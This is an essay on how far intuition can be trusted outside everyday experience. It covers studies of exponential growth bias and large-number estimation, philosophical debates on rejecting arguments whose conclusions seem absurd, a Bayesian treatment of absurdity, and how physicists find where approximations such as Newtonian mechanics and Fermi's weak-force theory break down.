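Psychologists have studied intuitions about exponential growth for half a century, and such growth is probably the best-tested case of quantities that quickly exceed everyday experience. A quantity grows exponentially when it is multiplied by the same number in every period. Suppose someone could fold a sheet of paper 0.1 mm thick in half 42 times. Each fold doubles the thickness, so ten folds multiply it by 1,024. The paper would be about 10 cm thick after 10 folds, 105 metres after 20, 107 km after 30 and 110,000 km after 40. After 42 folds it would be about 440,000 km thick, which is more than the distance to the Moon.

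Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975) asked people to continue exponential series by intuition. *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* summarises the result in a formula. If the true series is e^(bx), where x is the number of periods and b is the growth rate, people continued it roughly as α × e^(βbx). Here α was 1 or slightly higher, and β was typically below 0.2, so people took account of less than a fifth of the exponent. The experiments did not test paper folding, but with a β of 0.2, someone would treat the 42 folds in the example above as 8.4 and estimate a thickness of about 3.4 cm. As the title indicates, showing people more of the series did not improve their answers.

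People extend some trends more accurately than others. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) asked 521 people to extend trends in scatterplots. When the trend was a straight line, their answers were precise and largely unbiased. People seem to treat exponential growth as if it were closer to a straight line.

Other researchers have replicated the underestimation many times, including with money. In *Misunderstanding Savings Growth* (2011), most participants expected savings to grow linearly over 40 years. At 7% interest, 1,000 euros would grow to 3,800 euros linearly, but compounding turns them into about 15,000. *Exponential-growth bias and lifecycle consumption* reports that about a third of a representative American sample were fully biased, which means roughly that they ignored compounding. Stango and Zinman (2009),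 in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, found that more biased households borrow more and save less, even after controlling for many other differences. They can't rule out that an unmeasured trait explains both the bias and the financial behavior, but the link suggests that the error matters outside the laboratory.

People misjudged exponential growth during the COVID-19 pandemic, even though they had a strong reason to get it right. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, participants guessed the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days, from 17 to 21 March. On average, their guesses rose almost in a straight line and understated the growth by 45.7%. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, 122 participants each predicted how 20 graphs would continue. They underestimated most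 when the epidemic was well advanced and the graph had an ordinary scale, which is when the curve is steepest.

People also underrated the benefit of slowing an epidemic. If fast growth would lead to a million cases and slow growth to ten thousand, slowing it prevents 990,000. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* compares people's direct answers about the benefit with the difference between their own estimates for fast and slow growth. Depending on the wording, 66% or 76% gave a direct answer smaller than that difference, so their intuitions were inconsistent as well as too low.

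### Correcting for a known error

If people nearly always err in the same direction, they can correct for it. Someone who knows about exponential growth bias should expect their first guess about compound interest to be too low. But they won't know by how much, so they should calculate the answer if they can rather than just raise the guess.

The direction of the error also depends on the question. Cordes, Foltice and Langer (2019), in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, gave German business students 14 questions about household finance. When the students estimated what an investment would be worth in future, their typical answer was 54% too low. When they estimated what a future sum was worth today, it was 41% too high. Both errors come from underestimating growth, but a student who had learned only to raise every estimate would have made the second one worse. Similarly, the participants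 who estimated coronavirus cases guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two.

Presenting a series differently can help. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* reports that people made considerably smaller errors when they saw decreasing series instead of increasing ones, though even then only about a quarter of those who saw numbers gave answers that met the statistical standard. A logarithmic scale can also help. Each step up its axis multiplies the quantity by the same amount, so exponential growth looks like a straight line. In the study with 20 graphs, this brought predictions much closer to the truth. But in *Is my visualization better than yours?*, people who saw an ordinary scale underestimated growth, while people who saw a logarithmic one overestimated it. The logarithmic group also misread the small marks on the axis and had more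 trouble describing what the graph showed. In the representative American sample, a simple graphical aid made no difference.

Assuming that growth will continue forever is also the wrong way to correct for the bias. *Intuition and exponential growth* notes that exponential models fit many processes, including epidemics and the adoption of new technologies, but often only for some periods. An epidemic slows when it runs out of people to infect. Someone who has learned not to extrapolate in a straight line can then overestimate growth by as much as others underestimate it, and the experiments on exponential series don't show when a real process will stop being exponential.

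### Large numbers and large numbers of lives

People can misjudge large numbers even when nothing is growing. Landy, Silbert and Goldin (2013), in *Estimating Large Numbers*, asked American adults to place numbers on a line that ran from a thousand to a billion. If the line is a metre long, a million belongs about one millimetre from the left-hand end. About half of the participants spaced the numbers roughly correctly, but nearly all the others put a million close to the middle, where 500 million belongs. They apparently treated "thousand", "million" and "billion" as evenly spaced.

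Something similar happens when the numbers stand for lives. In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1997) asked people to evaluate aid that would save 4,500 refugees. People valued the aid more highly when the camp held 11,000 people than when it held 250,000. Unlike the position of a million on a number line, the correct value of saving 4,500 people can't be measured. Still, most people who compared the two camps side by side would probably find the difference hard to defend, so the intuition conflicts with their own principles.

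Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, found that people overestimate the frequency of rare causes of death and underestimate that of common ones. People also exaggerate certain causes, partly because those are easier to remember or imagine. Participants could not correct these errors even when told to avoid them. Knowing about a bias may therefore help little while one is forming an intuition, and more afterwards, when one can compare the intuition with statistics.

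This finding also makes it harder to say which way people err about disasters that have never happened. Yudkowsky suggests that people may underestimate the risk of human extinction because humanity has never experienced it, just as residents of a flood plain underestimate the next flood. But extinction is also rare and easy to imagine, and Lichtenstein and colleagues found that people overestimate such causes of death. Either tendency might be stronger. We know which way people err only for the kinds of judgment that someone has checked against the right answers, and nobody has been able to check judgments about an event with no past cases.

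### Errors about familiar things

Intuitions about familiar things can also be wrong. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but nearly everyone's first thought is 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20. Kahneman and Klein report that about half of the students at universities such as MIT, Princeton and Harvard give the wrong answer, as do about 90% at somewhat less selective ones.

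A task can be unfamiliar even when it involves familiar things, such as bats, balls and small sums of money. Shops price each item, so hardly anybody has to work out prices from a total and a difference, and nobody gets regular feedback on how well they do it. Much the same may be true of the falling ball that McCloskey's students misjudged, since people who catch balls learn where to put their hands without learning to describe the ball's path.

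Even training in the right subject may not make intuition reliable. In an early experiment, Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky asked experts in statistics, including two textbook authors, how many cases they would include in various studies. The experts chose badly when they followed their intuition, although they knew how to calculate the answer. Most researchers run only a few studies a year and may never learn that one failed because its sample was too small, so they get little of the prompt feedback that a chess player gets.

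### Does certainty fade outside the range?

Kahneman and Klein conclude that people cannot tell a correct intuition from a faulty one by how it feels. This makes the limits of intuition matter more, because people may not feel less sure when they cross them. Kahneman had experienced this himself as a young man in the Israeli army, where he assessed candidates for officer training. He felt that he got to know each candidate and could predict how they would do, and he kept feeling this even after statistics from the training school showed that his assessments were nearly worthless.

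Some writers go further and hold that confidence does not fall at all when people leave the range in which their judgment is good. The study by Cordes and colleagues provides a test of this claim. Its 76 participants had studied compound interest in their first year at university, and the 14 questions ranged from simple problems to ones that few of the students knew how to solve. The students answered every question first without a calculator and then with one. Each time, they stated the probability that their answer was within 10% of the correct value, and they earned more money if these probabilities were accurate.

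| Type of question | Confidence without calculator | Correct without calculator | Confidence with calculator | Correct with calculator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One growing sum | 42% | 11% | 89% | 89% |
| Two growing sums, added or subtracted | 32% | 5% | 83% | 87% |
| Two growth processes, multiplied | 34% | 8% | 80% | 78% |
| Many sums, growing for different lengths of time | 36% | 2% | 59% | 10% |

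Confidence fell on the harder questions, but by much too little. Without a calculator, the students' confidence was about one eighth lower on the hardest questions than on the easiest, while their share of correct answers was about four fifths lower. With a calculator, they were very well calibrated on the first three types of question, but on the last type they gave themselves a 59% chance of being right and were right 10% of the time. They had evidently noticed that these questions were harder, but not that they were getting nearly all of them wrong. This was only one group of business students, and the questions were hard mainly because they needed an unfamiliar formula, not because the numbers were enormous. The result suggests that a drop in confidence gives some warning of error, but too little to rely on.

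The students were no better at judging what would help them. Before using the calculator, they said they would pay about 8.50 euros to have it for a question, whatever the type. It would have raised their earnings by 8.23 euros on the simplest questions but by only 1.62 on the hardest, where they didn't know what to calculate. *Exponential-Growth Bias and Overconfidence* (Levy and Tasoff, 2016) likewise found that people were overconfident both in their own answers about exponential growth and in their ability to answer the questions with a spreadsheet.

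Some professionals do seem to know where their competence ends. Klein observed that weather forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists usually resist requests for judgments outside their field. Their professions have standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for mistakes. Good doctors can also sense when a case fits no familiar category and they need to search for the diagnosis deliberately. Kahneman and Klein reconcile this with their general conclusion by pointing out that such experts detect something unusual in the situation, rather than something wrong with their own intuition.

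They therefore think the safest way to assess an intuition is to ask how regular the environment is and what chance the person has had to learn it. But a new situation doesn't always look new. The hardest questions Cordes and colleagues asked were about savings and interest, just like the easy ones, so a student who had passed a course on compound interest had good reason to find them familiar.

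## When may an argument be rejected because its conclusion seems absurd?

Since a mistaken intuition can feel as certain as a correct one, it is hard to know what to do when an intuition conflicts with an argument. The Greek philosopher Zeno, for example, argued that nothing moves. On his account, a runner crossing a stadium first has to cover half the distance, before that a quarter, before that an eighth, and so on without end. The run therefore consists of infinitely many distances, which add up to an infinite distance, and nobody can cross an infinite distance in a finite time. So the runner never gets across, and the same goes for any other movement.

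Zeno's listeners could reason in the opposite direction. Things do move, so at least one of his premises must be false. This is a Moorean shift: they reject a premise of an apparently valid argument because they are less certain of it than of the belief that the conclusion contradicts. Logic permits it, since a valid argument shows only that we can't accept all the premises and deny the conclusion. It doesn't show which of these beliefs to give up. The listeners were right to go on believing in motion, although it took mathematicians some two thousand years to explain properly what was wrong. (The sum of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on gets ever closer to 1 but never exceeds it, so infinitely many distances can add up to a finite one.)

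Without the Moorean shift, people would have to accept every conclusion whose flaw they couldn't find, and a skilled debater could convince them of almost anything. But if they could use the shift without limit, they could reject any argument for a surprising truth. A physicist in 1905 could have replied to Einstein that time obviously passes at the same rate for everyone, so one of Einstein's premises must be false. Kant complained that appeals to common sense let "the dullest windbag" hold his own against the most profound thinker, in a passage that Susanna Rinard quotes in *Why Philosophy Can Overturn Common Sense*.

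### Moore's reply to the skeptic

The shift takes its name from the British philosopher G. E. Moore, who used it against skeptics about knowledge. One skeptical argument starts from the possibility that you are a brain in a vat and a scientist is feeding you false sensations. Everything would then appear as it does now, so appearances give you no reason to think that you have hands rather than that you are in the vat. The skeptic concludes that you don't know that you have hands. Moore answered such arguments by pointing to an object such as his own finger. He was more certain that he knew it was a finger than of any philosophical premise that implied otherwise, so he rejected the premise.

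Moore also offered a famous proof that there is a world outside the mind, by holding up one hand and then the other. Philosophers have argued a great deal about whether this proves anything. But Thomas Kelly, in *Faits mooréens et révision des croyances, ou le sceptique peut-il gagner ?*, the French translation of a paper from 2005, thinks that Moore's influence owes more to his defence against skeptics than to his attack on them. When Moore is defending, the burden of proof is on the skeptic, who has to produce a convincing argument that Moore doesn't know he has hands. Moore gives a reason to expect that every such argument will fail.

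Kelly explains this reason as a choice between two explanations. If someone examines an argument carefully and finds no flaw, either it has none or it has one that they are not clever or well informed enough to find. When the conclusion is that nobody knows anything about the world, Moore's followers consider a hidden flaw the better explanation. Kelly points out that this stubbornness is unusually modest, since it relies on their awareness of their own limits. The skeptic has to insist that an argument that appears flawless really is flawless, despite distrusting appearances everywhere else.

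An argument about a remote subject may well contain a hidden flaw, since people reason badly about such subjects. But if people also have poor intuitions about which conclusions are credible there, a strange conclusion is only weak evidence of a flaw.

### Knowledge and prejudice

*Common Sense as Evidence* (Kelly 2008) defends Moore against the obvious objection that he was being dogmatic, by appealing to the principle that people should take all their evidence into account. A detective who ignored every clue that was open to the slightest doubt might well arrest the wrong person. Some philosophers hold theories on which there are no tables or chairs. Most people know that there are tables, and Kelly argues that they would be ignoring relevant evidence if they set this knowledge aside when assessing such a theory.

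Kelly's defence applies only to what people really know, and he agrees that it would be dogmatic to reject a theory because it conflicts with a prejudice. He also admits that a prejudice can feel just like knowledge, and that people overestimate what they know far more often than they underestimate it. He answers that people can still recognise many clear cases of knowledge, such as knowing that cows are sometimes slaughtered for food. That seems right, but it doesn't help much with less clear cases, where Kahneman and Klein's two conditions are a better guide than how certain the intuition feels.

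Knowing something doesn't always entitle you to ignore later evidence against it. Suppose you toss a coin often enough to know that it is fair, and it then lands heads many times in a row. You can't dismiss this as a coincidence on the grounds that the coin is fair, because you no longer know that it is. Kelly contrasts this with a case in which he received letters for a Frederick Jacobs, whom nobody in his family had ever met. A passer-by who looked in the letterbox would have had some reason to think that Jacobs lived there. But Kelly knew who lived in his house, and the letters didn't undermine that knowledge, so he could reasonably dismiss them. An intuition about a remote subject is more like a passer-by's hunch about who lives in the house, which a few letters should change.

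Kelly thinks that many everyday beliefs are as secure as his knowledge of his own household. He concedes that much of what passes for common sense changes over time, including beliefs about the shape of the earth, but he holds that a "Hard Core" does not, such as the belief that many people have lived on the earth's surface. If a theory says there are no inanimate objects large enough to see, it conflicts with a vast number of these beliefs. Kelly argues that each belief adds something to the case against the theory, because the beliefs concern very different subjects and people acquired them in very different ways. He is answering the objection that they should count only once, just as a theory that denies the existence of twenty-dollar bills is no worse for denying ten-dollar bills as well. By the same standard, a single strong feeling that some claim is absurd counts for much less than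 a conflict with thousands of separate observations.

### Judgments about cases and general principles

Kelly's 2005 paper also contains an argument about method, which Rinard sets out and criticises. Philosophers often give up a general principle because of a single counterexample. Many used to define knowledge as true belief with a good justification. But someone who glances at a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours earlier forms a true belief about the time, with a good justification, yet doesn't seem to know what time it is. Cases like this persuaded most philosophers that the definition was wrong. Kelly infers that judgments about cases deserve substantial weight. The skeptic relies on some general principle about knowledge that conflicts with countless cases in which people seem to know things, so Kelly concludes that the principle should be rejected.

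Rinard answers that people can be wrong about a whole class of cases. For example, a gambler might always think that tails is due after a run of heads. If he learns the principle that each toss of a fair coin is equally likely to land either way, it will conflict with many of his past judgments, but he should obviously keep it. Those judgments all come from the same mistake, so, like the banknotes, they shouldn't count separately against the principle.

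Her other example is closer to skepticism. Someone who has never studied philosophy sees a book on a table and thinks he is justified in being absolutely certain it is there. A philosopher then tells him about an evil demon that could make him see a book that isn't there. He can't rule this out, so he should stop thinking that absolute certainty is justified, both here and in countless similar cases. Most philosophers would say he still knows the book is there. But the skeptic claims that people misapply the idea of knowledge just as they misapply the idea of certainty, and we can't refute this by pointing to the number of cases in which they would have to be wrong.

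When two beliefs conflict, we cannot always keep the one that seemed more obvious at first. It seems obvious that there are more positive whole numbers than positive even numbers, and much less obvious that two collections are equally large whenever we can pair off their members with none left over. But we can pair 1 with 2, 2 with 4, 3 with 6 and so on, so by this principle there are as many even numbers as whole numbers. Mathematicians kept the principle and gave up the obvious belief. Everyday experience includes only finite collections, where a part is always smaller than the whole, so it gives us no reason to trust the same intuition about infinite ones.

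These examples show that Kelly's rule has exceptions, but they don't show that skepticism is one of them. Pickavance (2011), in *Skeptics Can Win (But Almost Never Will)*, also argues that Kelly's critique of skepticism fails, though the title suggests he expects skeptics to succeed very rarely. In both the gambler's case and the case of infinite collections, we can explain why a whole class of intuitions went wrong. Without such an explanation, conflict with many of our judgments about cases is still a good reason to doubt a principle.

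### Why science succeeds where philosophy rarely does

Hardly anyone thinks that common sense should have prevailed over relativity. Kelly accepts this, but denies that philosophers can expect similar success, because scientists can confirm an incredible theory with surprising predictions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a theory seems to have a 1 in 10,000 chance of being true. It predicts an event that is certain if the theory is true, but has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening otherwise. If the event happens, the probability of the theory rises to about 91%. Even observers with no sympathy for the theory can see that the event has happened, and by their own earlier estimates they ought to change their minds.

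The theory that there are no chairs cannot gain support in this way because, as Kelly remarks, even a shortage of places to sit would not confirm it. Its supporters can offer only arguments, and how much people should trust an argument depends partly on how believable they already find its conclusion. Kelly thinks this would be true even if philosophers became as rigorous as mathematicians and agreed as often.

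If Kelly is right, whether people can check a strange claim's predictions matters more than whether the claim comes from a scientist or a philosopher. A scientist's claim about something nobody will be able to observe for a long time has much the same disadvantage as a philosopher's.

Rinard argues that if science can overturn common sense, then philosophy can too. According to special relativity, two events can be simultaneous for one observer but not for another, and neither observer is mistaken. In the rival "neo-Lorentzian" theory, one point of view gives the true answer about which events are simultaneous, but no experiment could reveal which one. The two theories make exactly the same predictions. Most scientists prefer relativity because it is simpler without this extra, undetectable fact.

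But the idea that we should prefer simpler theories is itself a philosophical premise. Those who accept relativity because it is simpler must trust this premise more than the common-sense belief that two events are either simultaneous or not. Rinard concludes that if one philosophical premise can be that strong, an argument made up entirely of such premises could also overturn common sense. She thinks that accepting most scientific discoveries that conflict with common sense also depends on a philosophical premise, because someone could always devise a theory that fits the data equally well and leaves common sense intact.

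Rinard uses an imaginary first scientist to answer the objection that scientists' premises deserve more trust because science has a good record. This scientist has all the evidence for relativity but no history of successful science to rely on. She thinks the scientist would still be justified in choosing the simpler theory.

Even the hard core of common sense, such as Moore's belief that he has hands, is open to evidence, at least in principle, though relativity arguably never touched it. Rinard imagines a person who agrees to donate their hands to make a cancer drug and wakes after surgery with artificial hands that look and feel exactly like real ones. This person should now believe that they have no real hands. Their experience would be the same if the doctors had lied and never operated, so to reach that conclusion they also need a premise about which explanation is better.

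Rinard seems right that observations alone don't overturn common sense. But in the case of relativity, they left very little for philosophy to decide. The neo-Lorentzian theory, like Einstein's, implies that a fast traveller ages less than the people who stay at home, and that speeds don't simply add together. The only part of common sense it saves is the idea that there is a true answer about whether distant events are simultaneous, and nobody can ever discover that answer.

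A purely philosophical argument also tends to need several debatable premises. If an argument has five independent premises and each is 90% likely, the chance that all of them are true is 59%. Philosophy can overturn common sense, as Rinard says, but I would therefore expect this to happen rarely, as Kelly says. Rinard herself rejects the argument for skepticism about the external world in other work, but she claims that nobody can dismiss it without examining its premises.

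### Subjects on which every theory is bizarre

The Moorean shift works best when there is a common-sense view to fall back on. *The Crazyist Metaphysics of Mind* (Schwitzgebel, 2014) argues that some subjects have none, and its main example is the metaphysics of mind. Schwitzgebel agrees that common sense serves people fairly well in practical dealings with objects and with each other, but it has been unreliable in cosmology, microphysics, probability theory, medicine and many other fields. He thinks metaphysics, the study of the fundamental nature of things, is more like these fields than like everyday life.

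Schwitzgebel calls a view bizarre if most people without special training confidently believe it is false. He argues that every detailed theory of the mind is bizarre in this sense. Materialists, for instance, hold that everything is made of matter, so they have to explain what makes a material state a pain. They could say that pain is a particular state of neurons, but then an alien with hydraulic machinery instead of neurons could never be in pain, even if it screamed when injured. If they say instead that pain is any state with the usual causes and effects of pain, then a machine built of beer cans and windmills might feel it.

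David Lewis suggested that pain is whatever state normally has pain's causes and effects in one's own population. Which state that is can change when other people die, so a sufficiently selective massacre might end a survivor's pain without affecting their body.

Materialists tend to explain consciousness by the brain's ability to process a great deal of information, represent its surroundings and respond to threats. The United States does all of this too, with people as its parts. Schwitzgebel thinks it is hard for materialists to say why the country isn't conscious, though he doesn't conclude that it is.

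Other theories have comparable problems. Dualists, who believe in immaterial souls, have to say which creatures have them and how a soul can move a body. Descartes held that animals have no more sensation than a clever machine. Thomas Reid, who is famous for defending common sense, held that physical objects cannot move anything unless an immaterial being intervenes. Idealists deny that there is a material world at all. David Chalmers, who looks for a compromise, has tentatively suggested that even thermostats have some simple form of experience.

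Schwitzgebel concludes that something bizarre must be true, because one of these approaches, or some compromise or rejection of them all, must be right. He thinks the best explanation is that common sense contradicts itself on the subject, in which case no consistent theory could satisfy all of it. Such a contradiction would be a useful warning sign, because people can discover it without knowing the right answer. The people who underrated the benefit of slowing an epidemic, for example, contradicted their own estimates of how fast it would grow.

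Schwitzgebel's evidence is inconclusive. He partly assumes that no developed metaphysical theory fits common sense, and invites readers to check this against their knowledge of the history of philosophy. Past failures also don't prove that nobody will ever find a theory that fits.

Even if Schwitzgebel is right that something bizarre must be true, this doesn't justify believing any particular bizarre claim. If four theories are equally bizarre and equally well supported, and exactly one of them must be true, each has a 25% chance. We can then be sure that something bizarre is true and still think each theory is probably false. Schwitzgebel says that people are not ordinarily justified in believing something bizarre without compelling evidence, and that probably none of the main options deserves much more than 50% confidence. Some claims deserve almost no confidence, such as the claim that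 people have immaterial souls for exactly seventeen minutes, starting on their eighteenth birthday. His more recent essay, *Consciousness, cosmology, and the collapse of common sense*, adds that people may never be able to find out which of the strange possibilities is true.

On many other subjects, at least one possible answer is quite ordinary. Absurdity can then count against the others, and the question is how much.

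### How much a feeling of absurdity should count

We can work this out with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. Suppose that an argument, considered on its own, makes a claim 30% likely. The claim also seems absurd. Let *t* be the share of true claims on the subject that seem absurd, and *f* the share of false ones that do. The probability that the claim is true is then:

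0.3*t* / (0.3*t* + 0.7*f*)

On a familiar subject, perhaps 90% of false claims and 5% of true ones would seem absurd. These figures are invented for illustration. If 300 of 1,000 claims with equally good arguments were true, 15 true claims and 630 false ones would seem absurd. A claim that seemed absurd would then have about a 2% chance of being true (15 in 645).

On a remote subject, 90% of false claims might again seem absurd, but so might 80% of true ones. Now 240 true claims and 630 false ones seem absurd, so a claim that seems absurd has a 240 in 870 chance of being true, or about 28%. The feeling of absurdity may be as strong as before, but it lowers the chance that the claim is true only slightly, from 30%.

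The same figures give these results for weaker and stronger arguments:

| Probability from the argument alone | If the claim seems absurd, familiar subject | If the claim seems absurd, remote subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.06% | 0.9% |
| 30% | 2% | 28% |
| 90% | 33% | 89% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 99.9% |

When a conclusion about a familiar subject seems absurd, it is more likely false than true, even if the argument for it would otherwise make it 90% likely. Strong enough evidence can still outweigh the apparent absurdity, so people can learn surprising truths. People who treat absurdity as decisive on every subject, a habit sometimes called the absurdity heuristic, go wrong mainly on remote subjects, where they reject many claims that deserve serious consideration.

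Discounting the intuition never makes a claim more likely than the argument alone does. Someone who learns that their intuition is worthless on some subject should go back to the probability the argument supported, whether that was 30% or 1%. That initial probability must not already include a deduction for absurdity, or the intuition will be counted twice. The argument may also be weaker than it looks, since its premises may rest on intuitions that are no better calibrated.

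We often don't know whether a subject is within the range of our intuition. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that it is, whether or not the claim is true. Then 42.5% of true claims would seem absurd to them, halfway between the 5% for subjects within the range and the 80% for subjects outside it, and the claim would have about a 17% chance of being true. This is well below what the argument alone supports, but far too high to dismiss.AHaving learned whether their intuition works on the subject, they could change this to 2% if it does or 28% if it doesn't. It would therefore help to have a way to find the limits of intuitive judgment before anyone knows the right answer.

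## How do physicists find where an approximation breaks down?

Physicists can often tell how wrong an approximation will be before they use it. Newton's formula for the energy of a moving object is a simple example. It gives an object of mass m and speed v a kinetic energy of ½mv². The correct formula, from Einstein's theory of relativity, is (γ − 1)mc², where c is the speed of light and γ stands for 1/√(1 − v²/c²). The two look unrelated, but we can rewrite Einstein's formula as a sum:

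½mv² × (1 + ¾(v/c)² + ⅝(v/c)⁴ + …)

If we keep only the 1 in the brackets, we get Newton's formula. At low speeds, v/c is tiny and its square is far smaller, so the other terms hardly matter. The largest of them is ¾(v/c)², so Newton's answer is too low by roughly that fraction.

| Speed | Error according to ¾(v/c)² | Actual error |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m/s (a car) | less than 1 part in 100 trillion | less than 1 part in 100 trillion |
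| A tenth of the speed of light | 0.75% | 0.75% |
| Half the speed of light | 19% | 19% |
| 90% of the speed of light | 61% | 69% |
| 99% of the speed of light | 74% | 92% |

Here v/c is the expansion parameter, a pure number that we use to estimate how wrong the approximation is. It has to be a pure number because a speed of 30 means little without units, and even 30 metres per second is slow only compared with another speed. The rule for the error is itself an approximation and becomes inaccurate near the speed of light, but by then the error it gives is already too large for most purposes.

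The table has no sharp boundary. Newton's formula can be used up to about 11% of the speed of light if an error of 1% is tolerable, but only up to about 340 km per second if the result must be accurate to one part in a million.

Other expansion parameters show where different parts of Newton's physics fail. For quantum effects, the parameter is the ratio of an object's wavelength, which is Planck's constant divided by the object's momentum, to the size of the object or of the space it moves in. A tennis ball at 30 m/s has a wavelength more than 10³² times smaller than the ball. An electron in a hydrogen atom has a wavelength about three times the atom's width, so Newton's mechanics fails there. For gravity, the parameter is GM/rc², where G is Newton's gravitational constant and r is the distance from the centre of a mass M. It is less than a billionth at the earth's surface and about two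 millionths at the sun's, but nearly 0.2 at the surface of a typical neutron star and 0.5 at the edge of a black hole. All these parameters are tiny in the mesocosm, which is why Newton's mechanics works so well there.

### Failure without warning

Newton could not have made this table, because it requires Einstein's formula. Newton couldn't have found the breakdown from ½mv² alone, since it gives a definite energy even for an object moving at the speed of light, or at twice that speed.

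Newton's law of gravity is similar. It makes the force between two bodies fall with the square of the distance between them. Carroll (2021), in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes*, points out that nobody could know in advance where this law would fail, or even under what kind of conditions. It fails where gravity is very strong, but it might instead have failed where gravity is very weak, or for objects made of antimatter. Rivat (2020), in *Effective Theories and Infinite Idealizations*, explains why the law itself couldn't be used to predict this. It contains only masses, a distance and the constant G, and no combination of G and the masses gives a particular distance at which to expect the law to fail. Calculating such a distance also requires a speed, which the law doesn't contain.

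Astronomers first noticed the failure of Newton's law of gravity in the orbit of Mercury. The orbit is an ellipse that slowly turns, mostly because of the pull of the other planets. In 1859 Urbain Le Verrier calculated that 35 arcseconds of turning per century remained unexplained. Simon Newcomb later corrected this to 43 arcseconds, about one eighty-fourth of a degree. Wells (2011), in *When effective theories predict*, recounts that hardly anybody blamed Newton's law. Le Verrier and others looked for an undiscovered planet closer to the sun, which they called Vulcan. By the 1890s most astronomers had given up on it, but as late as 1910 Newcomb still preferred assuming there was scattered matter near the sun to changing Newton's law. Einstein's general relativity then accounted for the missing 43 arcseconds.

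For Mercury, the expansion parameter GM/rc² is only about 25 billionths. Astronomers could still detect the error because it builds up over some 415 orbits a century and they can measure angles very precisely. An approximation with a small expansion parameter can therefore still be too inaccurate for some purposes.

Wells argues that physicists could have expected the failure long before Le Verrier. Many of them disliked Newton's assumption that gravity acts instantly across empty space. If gravity takes time to travel, the law should fail for bodies that move fast enough, and Mercury is the fastest planet. There was also no deep reason for the force to follow an exact inverse-square law. Wells considers a simple correction, in which the gravitational energy is multiplied by 1 + R/r for some unknown length R. Any such correction makes orbits turn. To match the turning of Mercury's orbit,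 R has to be 4.4 km. The same value predicts 8.6 arcseconds per century for Venus and 3.8 for the earth, and measurements give 8.4 ± 4.8 and 5.0 ± 1.2. Combined with the mass of the sun, R also gives a speed of 170,000 km per second, which is close enough to the speed of light, 300,000 km per second, to suggest a connection.

This reconstruction is impressive but benefits from hindsight. Wells concedes that nobody could have known beforehand at what speed the law would fail. He also concentrates on corrections that grow at short distances, although corrections that grow at long distances would have fit the principles physicists accepted at the time just as well. General doubts about Newton's law gave physicists good reason to expect it to fail somewhere, but astronomers still had to measure an orbit to find out where.

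### Trusting a theory without knowing what lies beyond it

Physicists now often allow for such corrections from the start. An effective theory describes what happens within a range of conditions and leaves open what happens outside it. Effective field theory applies this approach to the quantum fields that physicists use to describe particles and forces.

An approximation can work because many details of the world have almost no effect on each other. Wells gives the example of a football, whose path we can calculate without knowing where Uranus is. Uranus pulls on the ball with less than a ten-billionth of the earth's force. Similarly, what happens at extremely small distances usually has little effect at larger ones. *Quantum Field Theory and the Limits of Reductionism* (Adlam, 2024) explains that a probe can't reveal anything smaller than its wavelength, and that shorter wavelengths require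 higher energies. Particle physicists therefore use "small distance" and "high energy" almost interchangeably.

If unknown particles exist at some high energy Λ, experiments at a much lower energy E can't produce them, but the particles may still slightly alter the behaviour of the ones we know. Physicists write down every alteration that respects the symmetries of the theory, such as the principle that the same laws hold in all places and directions. The list is infinite, but every term must have the same units, and for all but a few terms this means dividing by a power of Λ. The effects of those terms are proportional to E/Λ, (E/Λ)², (E/Λ)³ and so on. If E is 1% of Λ, these come to 1%, 0.01% and 0.0001%. Physicists therefore need only the first few terms to reach a given accuracy, and they can measure the strength of those terms without learning what the unknown particles are.

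Physicists can see from the equations that this method stops working near Λ. Rivat illustrates this with a version of Newton's law that multiplies the force by a series of corrections in r₀/r, where r₀ is some short distance. If the series is simply 1 + r₀/r + (r₀/r)² + …, then at ten times r₀ it is 1 + 0.1 + 0.01 + …, which adds up to about 1.11. At r₀ it is 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which grows without limit. In the general case each term has its own unknown strength, so at r₀ physicists would have to measure infinitely many strengths before they could predict anything. Rivat calls this limit intrinsic, because it appears in the structure of the theory. The limits of Newton's original law are extrinsic, meaning that only experiments reveal them.

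Even so, to estimate Λ, physicists have to measure a small deviation and assume that the pure number in front of each term is around 1, an assumption known as naturalness. Suppose they find a deviation of 0.01% at an energy of 1 unit and attribute it to the (E/Λ)² term. Λ is then 100 units if the number in front is 1, but 10 units if it is 0.01 and 1,000 units if it is 100.

### Fermi's theory of the weak force

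Enrico Fermi's theory of the weak force is the classic case in which physicists found a limit in a theory's own equations. Fermi proposed it in 1934 to explain beta decay, a form of radioactivity in which a neutron turns into a proton and emits an electron and an antineutrino. He assumed that all four particles meet at a single point. The strength of the interaction depends on one number, the Fermi constant, which *Neutrino Physics* gives as about 0.0000117 per GeV². (A GeV is a billion electronvolts, slightly more than the energy contained in the mass of a proton.)

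Multiplying the constant by the square of an energy gives a pure number, which can serve as an expansion parameter. At a typical beta-decay energy of a thousandth of a GeV, it is about a hundred-billionth. At such energies, the theory works so well that *The Higgs Boson and its Physics* (2023) still describes it as the best explanation of how particles decay through the weak force.

At higher energies the theory gives impossible answers. *Gedanken Worlds without Higgs* (2009) works through a collision in which a muon neutrino and an electron turn into a muon, which is a heavier relative of the electron, and an electron neutrino. According to Fermi's theory, the amplitude for this, the number that physicists square to get a probability, is:

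G_F E² / (π√2)

Here G_F is the Fermi constant and E is the total energy of the collision, measured by someone who sees the two particles approach with equal and opposite momentum. The amplitude quadruples whenever the energy doubles. But it can't exceed 1, because the probabilities of all possible outcomes must add up to 100%. It reaches 1 at about 620 GeV, so the theory must be wrong above that energy.

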